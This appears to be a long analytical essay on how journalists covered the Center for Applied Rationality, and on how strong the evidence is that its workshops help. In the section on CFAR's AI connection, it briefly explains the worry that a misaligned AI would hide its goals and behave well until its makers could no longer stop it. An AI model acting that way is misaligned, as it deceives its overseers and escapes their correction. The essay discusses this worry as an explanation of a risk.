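# "The Happiness Code" and Press Coverage of the Center for Applied Rationality

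## What CFAR is and how the press first described it

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that runs multi-day workshops on reasoning, decision-making and habits. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine, founded it in 2011 and 2012. Its instructors turn findings from psychology, probability theory and behavioural economics into exercises, and call the result applied rationality. "Rationality" here means both forming beliefs that match the evidence (epistemic rationality) and acting in ways that achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality).

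CFAR has always been small, but reporters have written about it since 2012. It grew out of an institute whose founder thinks that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and many of its participants work in the technology industry. "The Happiness Code", Jennifer Kahn's January 2016 feature in The New York Times Magazine, is one of the most detailed accounts of a CFAR workshop. Other journalists had already presented CFAR as a self-help course, a Silicon Valley fashion and part of a movement concerned with AI. The accounts differ in large part because the journalists talked to different people for different lengths of time.

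### Origins and later history

Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped out before high school, taught himself cognitive science, and in 2000, at twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015) recounts this early history. Yudkowsky at first hoped to hasten the arrival of a superhuman AI, but his later work is about how to make one safe.

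An AI institute took an interest in teaching people to think because of the argument behind that work. An AI that can rewrite its own code might keep improving until it is far more intelligent than any person, and it could do harm without being hostile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and which would use people's atoms as raw material. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody must work out how to build an AI that shares human values before an indifferent one exists, and that this requires a group of exceptionally rational mathematicians, philosophers and programmers. Frank noted that AI researchers disagreed about whether such an explosion of intelligence was possible and whether a team of rationalists would be the best defence against it.

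Yudkowsky looked for such people through his writing. In 2006 he began a long series of blog posts on cognitive biases, self-improvement, physics and AI, and in 2009 they became the core of a new website, LessWrong. A year later he started *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers had found the site through the story. Both members and outsiders use the name "rationalist community" for the readers of LessWrong and a few related blogs, many of whom live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

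The workshops are slightly older than CFAR. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* begins with a week-long "minicamp" in May and June 2011. Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, advertised it on LessWrong as covering rationality, "awesomeness" and existential risk. That summer Critch taught at a workshop on "rationality and social effectiveness" sponsored by the Singularity Institute. Critch's *Rationality as a social movement* counts it among the events that led to CFAR. The founders incorporated CFAR as the Feynman Foundation in July 2011 and gave it its present name a year later.

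Benjamin Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, introduces Salamon as a mathematician, Critch as a research scientist and Smith as a mathematics and science educator. Galef, who hosted the podcast Rationally Speaking, moved from New York to join them. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, Critch explains the four's aims by asking whether people can do more good by learning about biases such as scope insensitivity (the tendency to care about a hundred victims roughly as much as a thousand), and whether practice can improve how groups reason together. He does not mention AI in this explanation.

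In October 2013, MIRI staff discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to large donors. One of them described the tactics as holding research workshops and trying to "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR" (Open Philanthropy, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). So at least some people at MIRI saw CFAR as the place where the community around their cause would grow, in the same months that newspapers were introducing it to readers as a source of tips.

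CFAR ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, most of them four and a half days long. Timelines Wiki lists seven in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety, and at the end of that year she replaced Galef as president. From 2018 CFAR and MIRI jointly ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. The Open Philanthropy Project gave CFAR $1,035,000 in July 2016 and another $1 million in January 2018, then ended its support in February 2020 with an exit grant of $375,000. The pandemic stopped the workshops a few weeks later, and in June the staff announced a sabbatical.

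The break lasted about five years. CFAR's *About* (2025) describes the end of the old programme with the phrase "we declared narrative bankruptcy" and invites people to "forge something new". Pilot workshops began in November 2025. The organisation now calls itself "a Center for Applied Rationality", with the indefinite article, and counts 1,317 workshop alumni.

### Self-improvement stories, 2012 to 2014

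George Dvorsky interviewed Galef for io9's *Why you're probably not as rational as you think you are*, which the science and futurism site published on November 2, 2012. The piece consists of a short introduction and seven questions to Galef. Dvorsky gave no first-hand account of a workshop, but Galef mentioned that CFAR had been holding three-day workshops and would run the next in mid-November, with a focus on entrepreneurs. She said that a perfectly rational person's confidence in a claim would match the evidence for it, and that such a person would not stay stuck in a job they hated. She described biases as cases where intuition and reflection fail to work together, so the remedy, in her view, is to understand one's feelings rather than suppress them. In her examples, people stay in a bad career because of the years they have already put into it, or keep children indoors for fear of kidnapping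 because kidnappings are vivid and car accidents are not.

Dvorsky brought up futurists, asking why "Singularity types" had taken to rationality so early. Galef called rationality "a mental technology". Dvorsky also asked why the same people liked Bayes' rule, the theorem that tells you how far to change your confidence in a theory when new information arrives. Galef guessed that they knew it from machine intelligence, which is the closest the interview comes to AI. She listed new technologies, epidemics and climate change among the problems that call for clearer thinking, but mentioned neither MIRI nor AI risk. Dvorsky had not asked how CFAR began, so the omission doesn't prove concealment, but io9 readers would have learned nothing about CFAR's origins from the interview.

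Angela Chen wrote *More Rational Resolutions* for The Wall Street Journal at New Year 2014. She opened by asking whether "goal factoring", one of CFAR's planning exercises, could help readers keep a resolution to exercise. She drew on a workshop CFAR had held the previous November in Ossining, New York, where 23 people heard that it helps to think of one's future self as a different person and that an "emotional library" of associations can reduce procrastination. Chen placed CFAR in a growing "rationality movement", but she described that movement as resting on bestsellers by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Ariely and on blogs such as LessWrong, whose readers look to science and hard data for ways to be effective, "whether in changing eating habits or changing the world".

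Chen seems to have sat in on the workshop. A bilingual reprint, Kekenet's *如何制定更理性的新年计划*, describes an instructor asking whether anyone has never written a computer program, and no hands go up. Galef responded to the suspicion that all this is overthinking by pointing to the audience, which was mostly software engineers, entrepreneurs, students and scientists. Unlike Dvorsky, Chen also asked whether such exercises change how people act from day to day. She put the question to Kahneman, the Nobel laureate whose research CFAR's instructors rely on, and he spoke of how difficult such change is.

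Fast Company, a business magazine, followed with an article by Elizabeth Segran on October 21, 2014. Its headline described a "Rationality movement that has Silicon Valley buzzing with positive thinking", which presents CFAR as a tech industry fashion. "Positive thinking" is an odd label, because Galef had told Dvorsky that confidence should follow the evidence, and following that advice will often make a person less hopeful.

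### Galef as spokesperson

Galef was well placed to explain CFAR to outsiders. She had studied statistics, done social science research at Columbia and Harvard Business Schools, and written for Slate and Scientific American, according to her O'Reilly speaker biography, *Julia Galef*. Her website lists ten articles that feature her, including all the pieces above, a second one in Fast Company about keeping a "surprise journal", and a Lifehacker column on wasting money. It also lists eight podcast appearances, four of them in 2013. CFAR relied on this coverage too, and five of the ten press quotations on its *Media & Mentions* page come from interviews with Galef.

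Galef's own description of CFAR, from about 2014 or 2015, is close to what the reporters wrote. She mentions more than 20 workshops on three continents, over 500 alumni, and sessions for Facebook and Twitter, and says that CFAR looks above all for people who want to improve the world. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had pledged $100,000 a year for five years to send Estonian students to CFAR. None of this is misleading, but most of the friendly coverage relied on little besides interviews with CFAR's president, which are a poor way to find out what happens in the evenings or what the other founders want.

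Galef was still associated with CFAR more than four years after she left its presidency. When Wallace profiled her in New York magazine in April 2021, under the line "The tech elite's favorite pop intellectual", CFAR had stopped its workshops. The profile still begins with CFAR's founding, which Wallace presents as an attempt to bring the rationalists' principles into everyday life. The opening doesn't mention MIRI or AI.

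### The view from Harper's

CFAR also drew unfriendly coverage, some of which contained little about CFAR itself. An undated commentary on a blog of The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, mocked the rationalists as "Vulcans" and "gurus of rational uplift" for Silicon Valley. The writer complained that they treat reason as something an individual can perfect from scratch, without the help of tradition, and cited the French Revolution as an example of where such confidence leads. Nearly all the evidence came from Yudkowsky's writings. On CFAR, the commentary included a joke about its acronym, a workshop price of $3,900, and the mistaken claim that MIRI ran it, when CFAR had been a separate corporation since 2011.

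Frank spent much more time with his subjects. He talked with Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in the summer of 2013, and the next day joined a long-weekend CFAR workshop at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, where he stayed with the other participants. Most were in their twenties, and there were about three men for every woman. They included employees of Google and Facebook, professional atheists and a scientist who studied soot. Classes took about six hours a day, and conversation went on well into the night. Galef opened Saturday with a talk about "running rationality on human hardware". On Monday, Critch closed the workshop in tears, grateful to live at a time when people could learn these things.

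CFAR's self-help is hard to separate from concern about AI, as one participant shows. Benja, a German student whom Frank had seen at MIRI the day before, had come to CFAR to stop procrastinating. He also thought there was only about a 30 percent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion.

Frank's verdict in Harper's is mixed. He found real curiosity, especially about ideas that can be tested, and "joy in meeting peers after years of isolation". He also called CFAR "insular, overhygienic, and witheringly focused on productivity". The word "overhygienic" puzzled a LessWrong reader, who had taken it as a complaint about hand sanitiser. Frank explained that he meant epistemic hygiene, the habit of guarding one's beliefs against bad reasoning. He also wrote at length about a sceptical roommate, a Google scientist, who liked everyone there but wondered whether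 effective, rational people would have come.

The article's subtitle is "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". "Apocalyptic" has some basis in Yudkowsky's fears about AI, and more in the views of Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute who came to the workshop's closing party. Vassar predicted a "fairly total" cultural transition between 2020 and 2035. "Libertarian" fits the investor Peter Thiel, whose lectures had first drawn Frank to the subject and who had invested in Vassar's medical company. It fits the workshop badly, because Frank writes that almost everyone there found politics upsetting and went back to philosophy and mathematics as soon as possible. He does write that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky all trust corporate capitalism to bring about abundance, but he does not quote Yudkowsky saying so, and he does not say this of CFAR's founders.

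Sam Frank told LessWrong readers soon afterwards that he had not written the headlines. He said that he did not consider CFAR or MIRI typical of Silicon Valley, but thought they were a poorly understood part of the Bay Area that still mattered. He also said that the strangeness had taken months to wear off for him. Some LessWrong readers thought his article was the best yet on their subculture. Another expected the magazine's readers to remember little more than "a guy who can't control his face".

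Frank's and Chen's workshops took place within a few months of each other, so changes at CFAR cannot explain much of the difference between the two articles. Both reporters encountered goal factoring. Chen's article describes it as a method for making better plans, such as a plan to go to the gym. Frank watched Geoff Anders teach it. Anders's organisation, Leverage Research, had funding from Thiel and a plan of nearly 300 steps for reaching an optimal world. His version of goal factoring took many tens of hours and traced every goal a person has to its root motives. He left early that Saturday to supervise his staff's experiment in sleeping three hours a night, with three twenty-minute naps during the day.

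## Jennifer Kahn's "The Happiness Code", January 2016

Jennifer Kahn, a contributing writer for The New York Times Magazine, attended a CFAR workshop two years after Sam Frank's long weekend in Berkeley. *The Happiness Code* (Kahn, 2016) describes four days in the summer of 2015 at a house in San Leandro, a suburb on the east side of San Francisco Bay. The fee was $3,900. There were 36 participants, and 48 people shared the house. The 80-minute sessions filled nine hours a day, compared with the six or so hours of classes Frank had counted. Galef insisted that Kahn sleep on site with everyone else.

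That condition probably improved the article. Most earlier reporters had relied on interviews with Galef, whereas Kahn could watch people between classes and after dark. When she excused herself from one conversation, the other person said "I will allow you to disengage" and bowed. The only older participant, a man in his fifties, called himself polyamorous and "part Vulcan". Kahn also reported that MIRI had provided CFAR's original funding and that the two organisations shared an office, which io9's readers had not learned from Galef.

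### The exercises

As Kahn presents it, CFAR's premise is that people make predictable mistakes, many of them known to behavioural economists, and can train themselves to make fewer. One of her examples is risk aversion. Many people take a certain $1,000 over an 80 percent chance of $1,400, although the gamble is worth $1,120 on average.

Taking the sure sum is not necessarily an error. Choosing the option with the higher average makes sense for someone who values every extra dollar equally, or who will face the same choice so often that luck evens out. But most people value an extra dollar less the more they already have. Economists often model this by assuming that the value of money rises with the logarithm of a person's total wealth. Under that model, someone with less than about $830 does better to take the $1,000, and anyone richer does better to gamble. A person who needs $1,000 for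 rent due Friday has another reason to refuse the bet. Kahn's example therefore suits people who can spend $3,900 on a workshop better than it suits people in general.

Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR employee, wrote up the exercises for people who had taken the classes. His *Participant Handbook* (2021) gives the steps for each exercise and grades CFAR's confidence in it, from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". This edition came out after Kahn's workshop, and some of the classes had changed by then.

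A trigger-action plan links a cue to a small action. You choose a goal, find a cue that will occur anyway, choose an action to follow it, and rehearse the link in your imagination, ideally ten times. For someone who wants more exercise, the cue might be the feel of the metal door handle at work, and the action might be to look at the stairs. Sabien recommends planning only to look at the stairs, because climbing them takes willpower and plans that take willpower often fail. Psychologists had studied such plans long before CFAR taught them. Sabien cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, which tested the planning technique rather than a CFAR workshop. It found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which puts the average person who made a plan ahead of roughly three quarters of those who did not.

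Goal factoring has much less research behind it. Sabien writes that it does not derive from "any particular body of psych research" and that CFAR refined it through practice. In Kahn's example, a person who wants a promotion lists the benefits they expect from it, such as more money, more respect and more interesting work, and then looks for another way to get each one. A job elsewhere might bring the money, and a change of project might make the work more interesting. To check the list, the person imagines a button that would deliver every benefit on it without the promotion. Any reluctance to press the button suggests that the list is missing something, perhaps the wish to have beaten a colleague. The person may still decide to go for the promotion, and Sabien warns against starting the exercise with the conclusion already fixed.

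Valentine Smith had used the method on his own work as a teacher. Marking papers took hours, so he listed six purposes it served, including giving students feedback and showing that he cared. He considered alternatives such as giving random grades and seeing whether dealing with the complaints took less time. He eventually had students mark their own tests, changing pens when he projected each solution. Sabien reports that this served all six purposes in less time.

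In comfort-zone expansion, people try something they feel blocked from doing. In Sabien's example, a woman called Alex, who wonders whether she should be more assertive, goes to a shopping mall and walks straight towards a crowd coming the other way. The first time, she veers off. After a few more attempts, she notices that people step aside. Early versions of the exercise drew heavily on exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in gradually stronger doses. CFAR moved away from that model because it is based on the assumption that the fear is mistaken, and people had used it to push themselves into behaviour they later regretted. The later version leaves open whether the fear is sensible.

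Propagating urges is a technique for pursuing goals whose rewards are distant. In Kahn's example, jujitsu takes years to learn and staying on the sofa is comfortable now, so a person needs a mental image of the goal that is vivid and pleasant enough to motivate them to practice today. CFAR later replaced this exercise. *Internal Double Crux*, a CFAR teaching text that gives "propagating urges" as the technique's former name, describes its aim as motivation without "coercion or self-deception". The person writes out a debate between, for example, the wish to go running and the wish to watch Netflix. Before adding a point for one side, they must acknowledge some truth in what they just wrote for the other. The new exercise doesn't assume that the person should go running. It also has no formal research behind it, and CFAR classed it as preliminary.

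### Kahn's doubts

Kahn worried that the exercises were shallow fixes for problems that might need therapy. Sabien concedes part of this in CFAR's own materials, writing that someone who keeps noticing the stairs and never wants to climb them has "a different sort of bug", which a trigger-action plan will not solve. By 2021 the curriculum also included methods openly borrowed from psychotherapy. One class taught a version of Focusing, Eugene Gendlin's method of putting vague bodily feelings into words, and internal double crux drew on a school of therapy that treats the mind as a family of parts. These methods go deeper than trigger-action plans, but they also make Kahn's concern more pressing, because the founders' backgrounds were in mathematics, statistics and teaching, and painful memories are harder to handle in a shared house than everyday problems such as a full inbox.

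Kahn's best-known criticism is that the groupthink and the lack of privacy "felt creepy, even cultish". CFAR had practical reasons for keeping everyone together, which Sabien explains in the handbook's advice to "be present". He says that people who keep answering messages stay in their ordinary frame of mind and reinforce the habits they came to change. He adds that even slight disengagement makes it hard to get anything out of a workshop, which then confirms the participant's suspicion that there was nothing to get. That may well be true, but it is awkward to tell sceptics this, because it explains away their doubts in advance. The handbook does ask participants to set such doubts aside only as an experiment and to "judge for yourself", and it tells readers not to do anything that seems like a bad idea.

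In Kahn's article, "cultish" describes how four crowded days felt to a visitor. Long hours, private jargon and little time alone are common in groups that control their members, but also at military training courses and summer camps. Her account does not mention more serious signs, such as pressure to hand over savings, break with relatives or stay when one wants to leave. Most of these would be hard to see in four days, so the article is weak evidence either way on whether CFAR was a cult.

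Kahn also found Smith's manner "messianic". He told her that CFAR was trying to invent "parkour for the mind". Some insiders later had related worries. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session with CFAR's staff, the LessWrong contributor Ben Pace recalled that Smith, after leaving CFAR, had announced that he had experienced enlightenment. When someone asked for evidence that a third party could check, Smith seemed to Pace to be genuinely confused by the request. Pace was surprised that this side of Smith had fitted so naturally into CFAR. A former employee replied that it had not, and that there was "definitely friction". Pace had also had valuable experiences with Smith at CFAR events and admired several of his essays.

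Kahn's habits improved after the workshop, but she could not isolate the cause and did not claim to. It might have been the exercises, but it might equally have been four days of thinking about her habits, the company of 36 people doing the same, or the knowledge that she would have to write about the results. One participant's experience, with no comparison group, cannot separate these explanations.

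### Silicon Valley and the AI connection

Kahn lists CFAR's ties to the technology industry, including Facebook, the Thiel Fellowship (Peter Thiel's programme that pays young people to skip or leave university) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These ties support her description of CFAR as popular with people who treat personal development as "just another optimization problem".

Tallinn's interest went beyond productivity. In an endorsement on CFAR's press page, he writes that he sends winners of mathematics and science Olympiads to the workshops because the future needs researchers and innovators "who can think about risks". In another endorsement, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, writes that four of its five co-founders were CFAR alumni. General workshops on reasoning were thus already bringing together people who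 went on to work on AI risk, whatever their reasons for attending.

Kahn's account of that risk is the weakest part of her article. She writes that Yudkowsky feared machines would become sentient and hide it. In Yudkowsky's own writing, the danger does not depend on sentience. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for instance, needs no feelings or inner life. In blog posts from late 2008, Yudkowsky urged designers to avoid making an AI sentient if they could, because a sentient one might be a being they could wrong. Kahn was more accurate about the hiding. An AI whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it, whether or not it was conscious. The mistake about sentience matters because a fear of machines waking up sounds like science fiction and doesn't explain why anyone would respond by teaching people to reason.

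Her portrait of Yudkowsky has a similar problem. She calls him "compulsive and rather grandiose" and says that he is known for proclaiming an imminent AI apocalypse. As support, she quotes him saying that he would not be surprised "if tomorrow was the Final Dawn" and that his efforts might decide whether most of humanity lives or dies. The words are his, but Kahn uses the present tense for quotations that, as a LessWrong reader pointed out, date from 2001 or earlier, when he was in his early twenties at most. He had at first hoped to hasten superhuman AI, so he may not even have meant the "Final Dawn" as a warning. When Kahn first introduces him, earlier in the article, she remarks that CFAR's sessions have become popular "despite this", meaning his schooling, his writing about polyamory and his fears about AI.

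### "Disguise" and "value neutral"

Two remarks by CFAR's founders bear more directly on its aims. Salamon spoke of having to "disguise the epistemic rationality content", the part of the teaching about forming true beliefs. Galef called CFAR "value neutral".

Salamon's remark sounds worse than it probably was. People paid for workshops to get more done, and lessons on weighing evidence are harder to sell, so including them without drawing attention to them is not in itself sinister. A CFAR staff member gave a similar explanation in the 2019 question-and-answer session, writing that habits of explicit, checkable reasoning are difficult to teach to people who want personal benefits, because the group gains most from them.

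But Salamon had a particular reason to care about that content. On December 3, 2016, less than eleven months after Kahn's article appeared, she announced a change of mission in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR would try to improve how people think, individually and together, among the fairly small number working on existential risk. She thought poor collective reasoning held back work on AI safety more than a lack of supporters did. She said CFAR wanted to reach AI researchers and graduate students, "rationality geeks", and effective altruists (people who try to direct their money and careers to where they do the most good). The general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still needed the fees.

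Galef's phrase does not fit this plan, and Salamon acknowledged the mismatch nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She wrote that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation that favoured no particular cause. She attributed such lapses of integrity to poor planning, not "strategic deviousness". Galef was probably sincere in describing the organisation she had set out to build, while Salamon probably valued it largely for what it could do about AI. Kahn's article included both remarks but nothing to show readers that the founders disagreed.

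Commenting on Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon described the new mission as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not found a clear way to say it. The slogan is less contradictory than it looks. If reducing the risk requires people who see the problem accurately, then teaching them a conclusion about AI would defeat the purpose, and CFAR would have to let them reason their way to their own answers.

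Some of CFAR's supporters doubted that it could do this. One small donor, who had attended a 2011 minicamp, expected to stop giving. The donor argued that staff who work and socialise mainly with people worried about AI will be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that support that worry. Progress on AI risk is also hard to measure, so CFAR would have few ways to find out that its methods didn't work. A participant in that year's May workshop wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". Others welcomed the candour, and one argued that people who know their colleagues share a goal can coordinate much better. Three years later the staff said they still did a lot of recruitment and education for AI alignment research, and that they would not be happy doing only that.

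### How readers took the article

The reader who posted the article on LessWrong called it "mostly quite positive", with some eye-rolling at Yudkowsky, cryonics and polyamory. One commenter was delighted to see the community in the Times. Another thought the description of Yudkowsky was fair, apart from the words "despite this".

Commenters on the Times's website were warier, according to a LessWrong reader who went through their responses. They balked at the price and compared CFAR with est, a programme of expensive and exhausting self-improvement seminars from the 1970s. The LessWrong reader thought the workshop resembled est in its intensity, but noted that CFAR did not press participants to buy further courses, and wondered whether a series of six-hour, one-day classes would be better. Other commenters saw little difference between the workshop and cognitive behavioural therapy, which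 works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The LessWrong reader guessed that a workshop cost less than a year of therapy and asked how the results compared.

The first quotation on CFAR's press page is a passage in which Kahn contrasts the group with self-help books that promise change without effort, and writes that the group's attention to science and tiresome practice "can seem almost radical". The extract ends just before a sentence beginning "Yet", in which Kahn observes that the promise of a better self within reach is a familiar one. Organisations usually trim reviews this way, but anyone who came across the article through CFAR's page would have taken it for an endorsement.

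One LessWrong commenter wrote that CFAR should publish success rates for every cohort, along with the number of people who had asked for refunds.

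## Vice's 2016 report and the evidence that the workshops help

Four months after Kahn's article, Louise Matsakis wrote about CFAR for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* opens with Melissa Beswick, a research coordinator at the University of Pennsylvania. Beswick had tried for years to swim laps regularly but had never kept it up for more than a couple of weeks. In the autumn of 2015 she spent five days at a CFAR workshop in a cramped hostel with about three dozen other people, most of them young tech workers. By May 2016 she was swimming two or three times a week.

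Matsakis discloses in her first sentence that Beswick is one of her closest friends. As a close friend, she was in a good position to know whether Beswick really had tried and failed before. But she probably wouldn't have written the article if Beswick had come home from California and still didn't swim. Matsakis gives no first-hand account of a workshop. Besides Beswick, she relied on an interview with Galef, an email from Salamon, and Ben Pace, a 19-year-old Oxford student who had liked his workshop enough to persuade a friend to attend a later one. She quotes no disappointed participants or outside psychologists.

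### The mind as a computer

Matsakis focuses on CFAR's habit of describing the brain as a kind of computer. One of Beswick's first tasks was to write a "bugs list" of her own thinking errors, and she said participants and staff used programming and AI terms throughout. Sam Frank had noticed the same habit in 2013, when he heard Galef talk about "human hardware".

Galef gave Vice a more exact version of the comparison, using the example of an algorithm that applies Bayes' rule, as some spam filters do. Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, and that the word "lottery" appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of other mail. When a message with that word arrives, the filter raises its estimate that the message is spam from 50 percent to about 95 percent. People, Galef said, tend to look for an explanation that lets them keep their pet theory. Matsakis concludes that simple AI is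 sometimes better than people at adjusting its beliefs. That is true in a narrow sense, but a programmer has already decided what the filter will treat as evidence. Deciding what counts as evidence is usually the harder part, and someone wondering whether to leave a career has to do it alone.

### Two disagreements with Kahn

Matsakis writes that the "propagating urges" class is named after backpropagation, the machine-learning method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Galef had told Kahn that the exercise extended operant conditioning, in which a reward makes a person or animal more likely to repeat whatever came before it. Both accounts can be true, because Matsakis was explaining the name and Galef the method. In both backpropagation and operant conditioning, credit or blame for a result is passed back to the steps that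 led to it. The exercise does something similar by tying the pleasure of a distant goal to today's practice.

Matsakis doesn't say who told her about backpropagation, and the name may have a simpler origin. Salamon's LessWrong essay *Urges vs. Goals* contrasts goals with urges, which it describes as concrete emotional pulls, such as the urge to drink the hot cocoa in front of her. Someone starting from that contrast might well want the pull to spread from the cocoa to the goals, without having machine learning in mind.

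The other disagreement is about why CFAR exists. Salamon told Vice that she had been training new people at MIRI, which "in practice required a lot of rationality training", and came to think the exercises were worth developing in their own right. She ran a test workshop and was so impressed by one participant, Andrew Critch, that she made him an instructor halfway through. Kahn instead traces CFAR to the way people dismissed the risk from AI.

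A footnote in a fundraising appeal that CFAR posted in December 2013 connects the two stories. CFAR's staff wrote that MIRI "did not gain traction" until it made rationality an explicit part of its message, perhaps because thinking about AI depends heavily on particular mental skills. If so, the people who dismissed the risk and the recruits who needed training lacked the same skills, and Salamon could have had both in mind.

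Readers still learn more from Kahn's version. Matsakis says that CFAR grew out of MIRI but doesn't explain why MIRI cared how people think. She introduces MIRI only as a research firm that shares CFAR's offices, and never mentions that it studies the dangers of AI. She comes closest in her last sentence, with a joke about what to do "if the robots do come for us".

### The randomised trial

Unlike most earlier reporters, Matsakis asked for evidence that the workshops help. She writes that CFAR admitted 50 people to a workshop but allowed only 25 to attend. Both groups answered surveys about their thinking and habits, and so did people close to them. Those who attended showed a statistically significant fall in neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and low moods) and a less significant rise in self-efficacy (the belief that one can achieve one's goals).

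The numbers in the 2013 appeal are different. In that appeal, CFAR said it had randomly admitted 15 applicants to its first minicamps and kept 17 others as controls. The neuroticism result came from two survey items, one about being relaxed and handling stress well, and the other about getting nervous easily (p = .002). The self-efficacy result came from a shortened version of a standard scale (p = .007). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the workshop had no effect.

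Vice and CFAR were almost certainly describing the same trial. The measures match, and *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a later report by CFAR's own researcher, Keys, mentions only one randomised trial, in 2012. The figure of 50 may be a mistake, or it may be the number of people CFAR first enrolled, in which case 18 of them dropped out and the trial was weaker than it looks.

People who apply to a self-improvement workshop are probably already trying to change their lives, so comparing them with people who never applied would give CFAR credit for efforts they would have made anyway. Admitting applicants at random avoids this problem by spreading such people across both groups. With only 32 people, though, the groups could still differ by chance.

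The controls had no alternative activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of spending several days among friendly, ambitious strangers. This may not matter to someone deciding whether to attend, since Keys counts a new friendship or a changed self-image among the workshop's effects, along with anything learned in class. But it matters a great deal for Matsakis's theme, because the trial gives no reason to think that the computer comparisons were responsible for any benefit. CFAR could have tested that by sending the controls on a different retreat of the same length. The participants also knew which group they were in, and the friends who answered questions about them probably did too, so anyone who expected the workshop to help could have let that expectation influence their answers.

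Testing many outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes and nothing has really changed, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold of p < .05. A strict correction divides that threshold by the number of outcomes tested. By that standard, the neuroticism result remains significant if CFAR tested no more than 25 outcomes, and the self-efficacy result if it tested no more than seven. CFAR promised to publish the details soon, "including a much larger number of negative results", but does not seem to have published a full list or the effect sizes. The self-efficacy result therefore looks doubtful, though the neuroticism result might survive the correction.

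Three of the negative results appear in the appeal itself, which reports that income, happiness and exercise "did not visibly trend upward" a year later. Matsakis mentions none of them, although her article opens with Beswick, who credits CFAR, at least in part, with getting her to exercise. The trial doesn't refute Beswick's account, because a simple comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. But readers of that account would have wanted to know that CFAR had measured exercise and found no visible improvement.

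### The larger survey

Between February 2014 and April 2015, CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before their workshops. About a year later, 135 of them answered again. CFAR had no control group this time, because finding people who want to attend and then keeping them away for a year is expensive. Keys reports that 13 of 24 measures improved significantly, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

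Most of the changes were small. Emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) rose by 0.13 standard deviations, self-efficacy by 0.16, and conscientiousness by 0.24. Income and hours worked did not change. If the true effects on emotional stability and self-efficacy are about that size, a trial with 32 people would miss each of them roughly nine times out of ten, so the 2012 results were either lucky or exaggerated. Keys gives a similar warning about the trial, noting that small samples and many outcomes produce false positives and inflate the effects that reach significance.

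The three largest improvements were on questions CFAR had written itself. The largest, 0.45, was in how people approach projects, for example by planning for obstacles. The next, 0.41, was in whether they felt that their emotions helped or hindered them. Keys advises putting less weight on these two results because the workshops teach people which answers are good. After hearing for four days that they should anticipate obstacles, people may report doing so more often even if their behavior hasn't changed. The third, a rise of 0.36 in satisfaction with work or studies, is less open to this objection.

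Keys also examined other ways the survey could mislead:

- **Missing answers.** People who gained nothing may not have bothered to reply. Keys chased the participants of the last two workshops until 88 percent had answered, and their average improvement matched that of the whole sample.
- **Growing up.** The average participant was about 27, and people that age change anyway. But conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, and people who answered after a longer gap had not improved more than people who answered sooner.
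- **Bad timing.** People may sign up when life is going badly and then recover, with or without CFAR. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point, and the answers averaged out close to neutral.

The checks on missing answers and growing up are fairly convincing, but the poll of colleagues is only five guesses by people who work for CFAR. The lack of a link with time doesn't help either, because people recovering from a bad few months would improve early and then level off. A comparison with applicants who wanted to come but had a scheduling conflict would have been easy and much more informative.

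The survey also contains very little about accurate beliefs, which Galef had emphasised to Vice. Keys included tests of four reasoning errors, but participants showed no significant bias on three of them even before the workshop, so there was nothing to reduce. In the fourth test, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Half of the participants answered before the workshop, and 34 percent of them got it right. The other half answered a year later, and 43 percent got it right, a difference that could easily be chance. CFAR therefore had some evidence that people felt better and worked with more motivation after a workshop, but almost none that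 they reasoned better.

### Testimonials and ratings

Participants have rated the workshops highly. In 2013 their average answer to CFAR's question "Are you glad you came?" was 9.3 out of 10, and CFAR (2025) gives 9.2 for its pre-pandemic workshops. The same page lists an increase in life satisfaction of 0.17 standard deviations after a year, which would move an average person to about the 57th percentile. The page doesn't mention a control group, and Keys's survey, which has the same figure, didn't have one.

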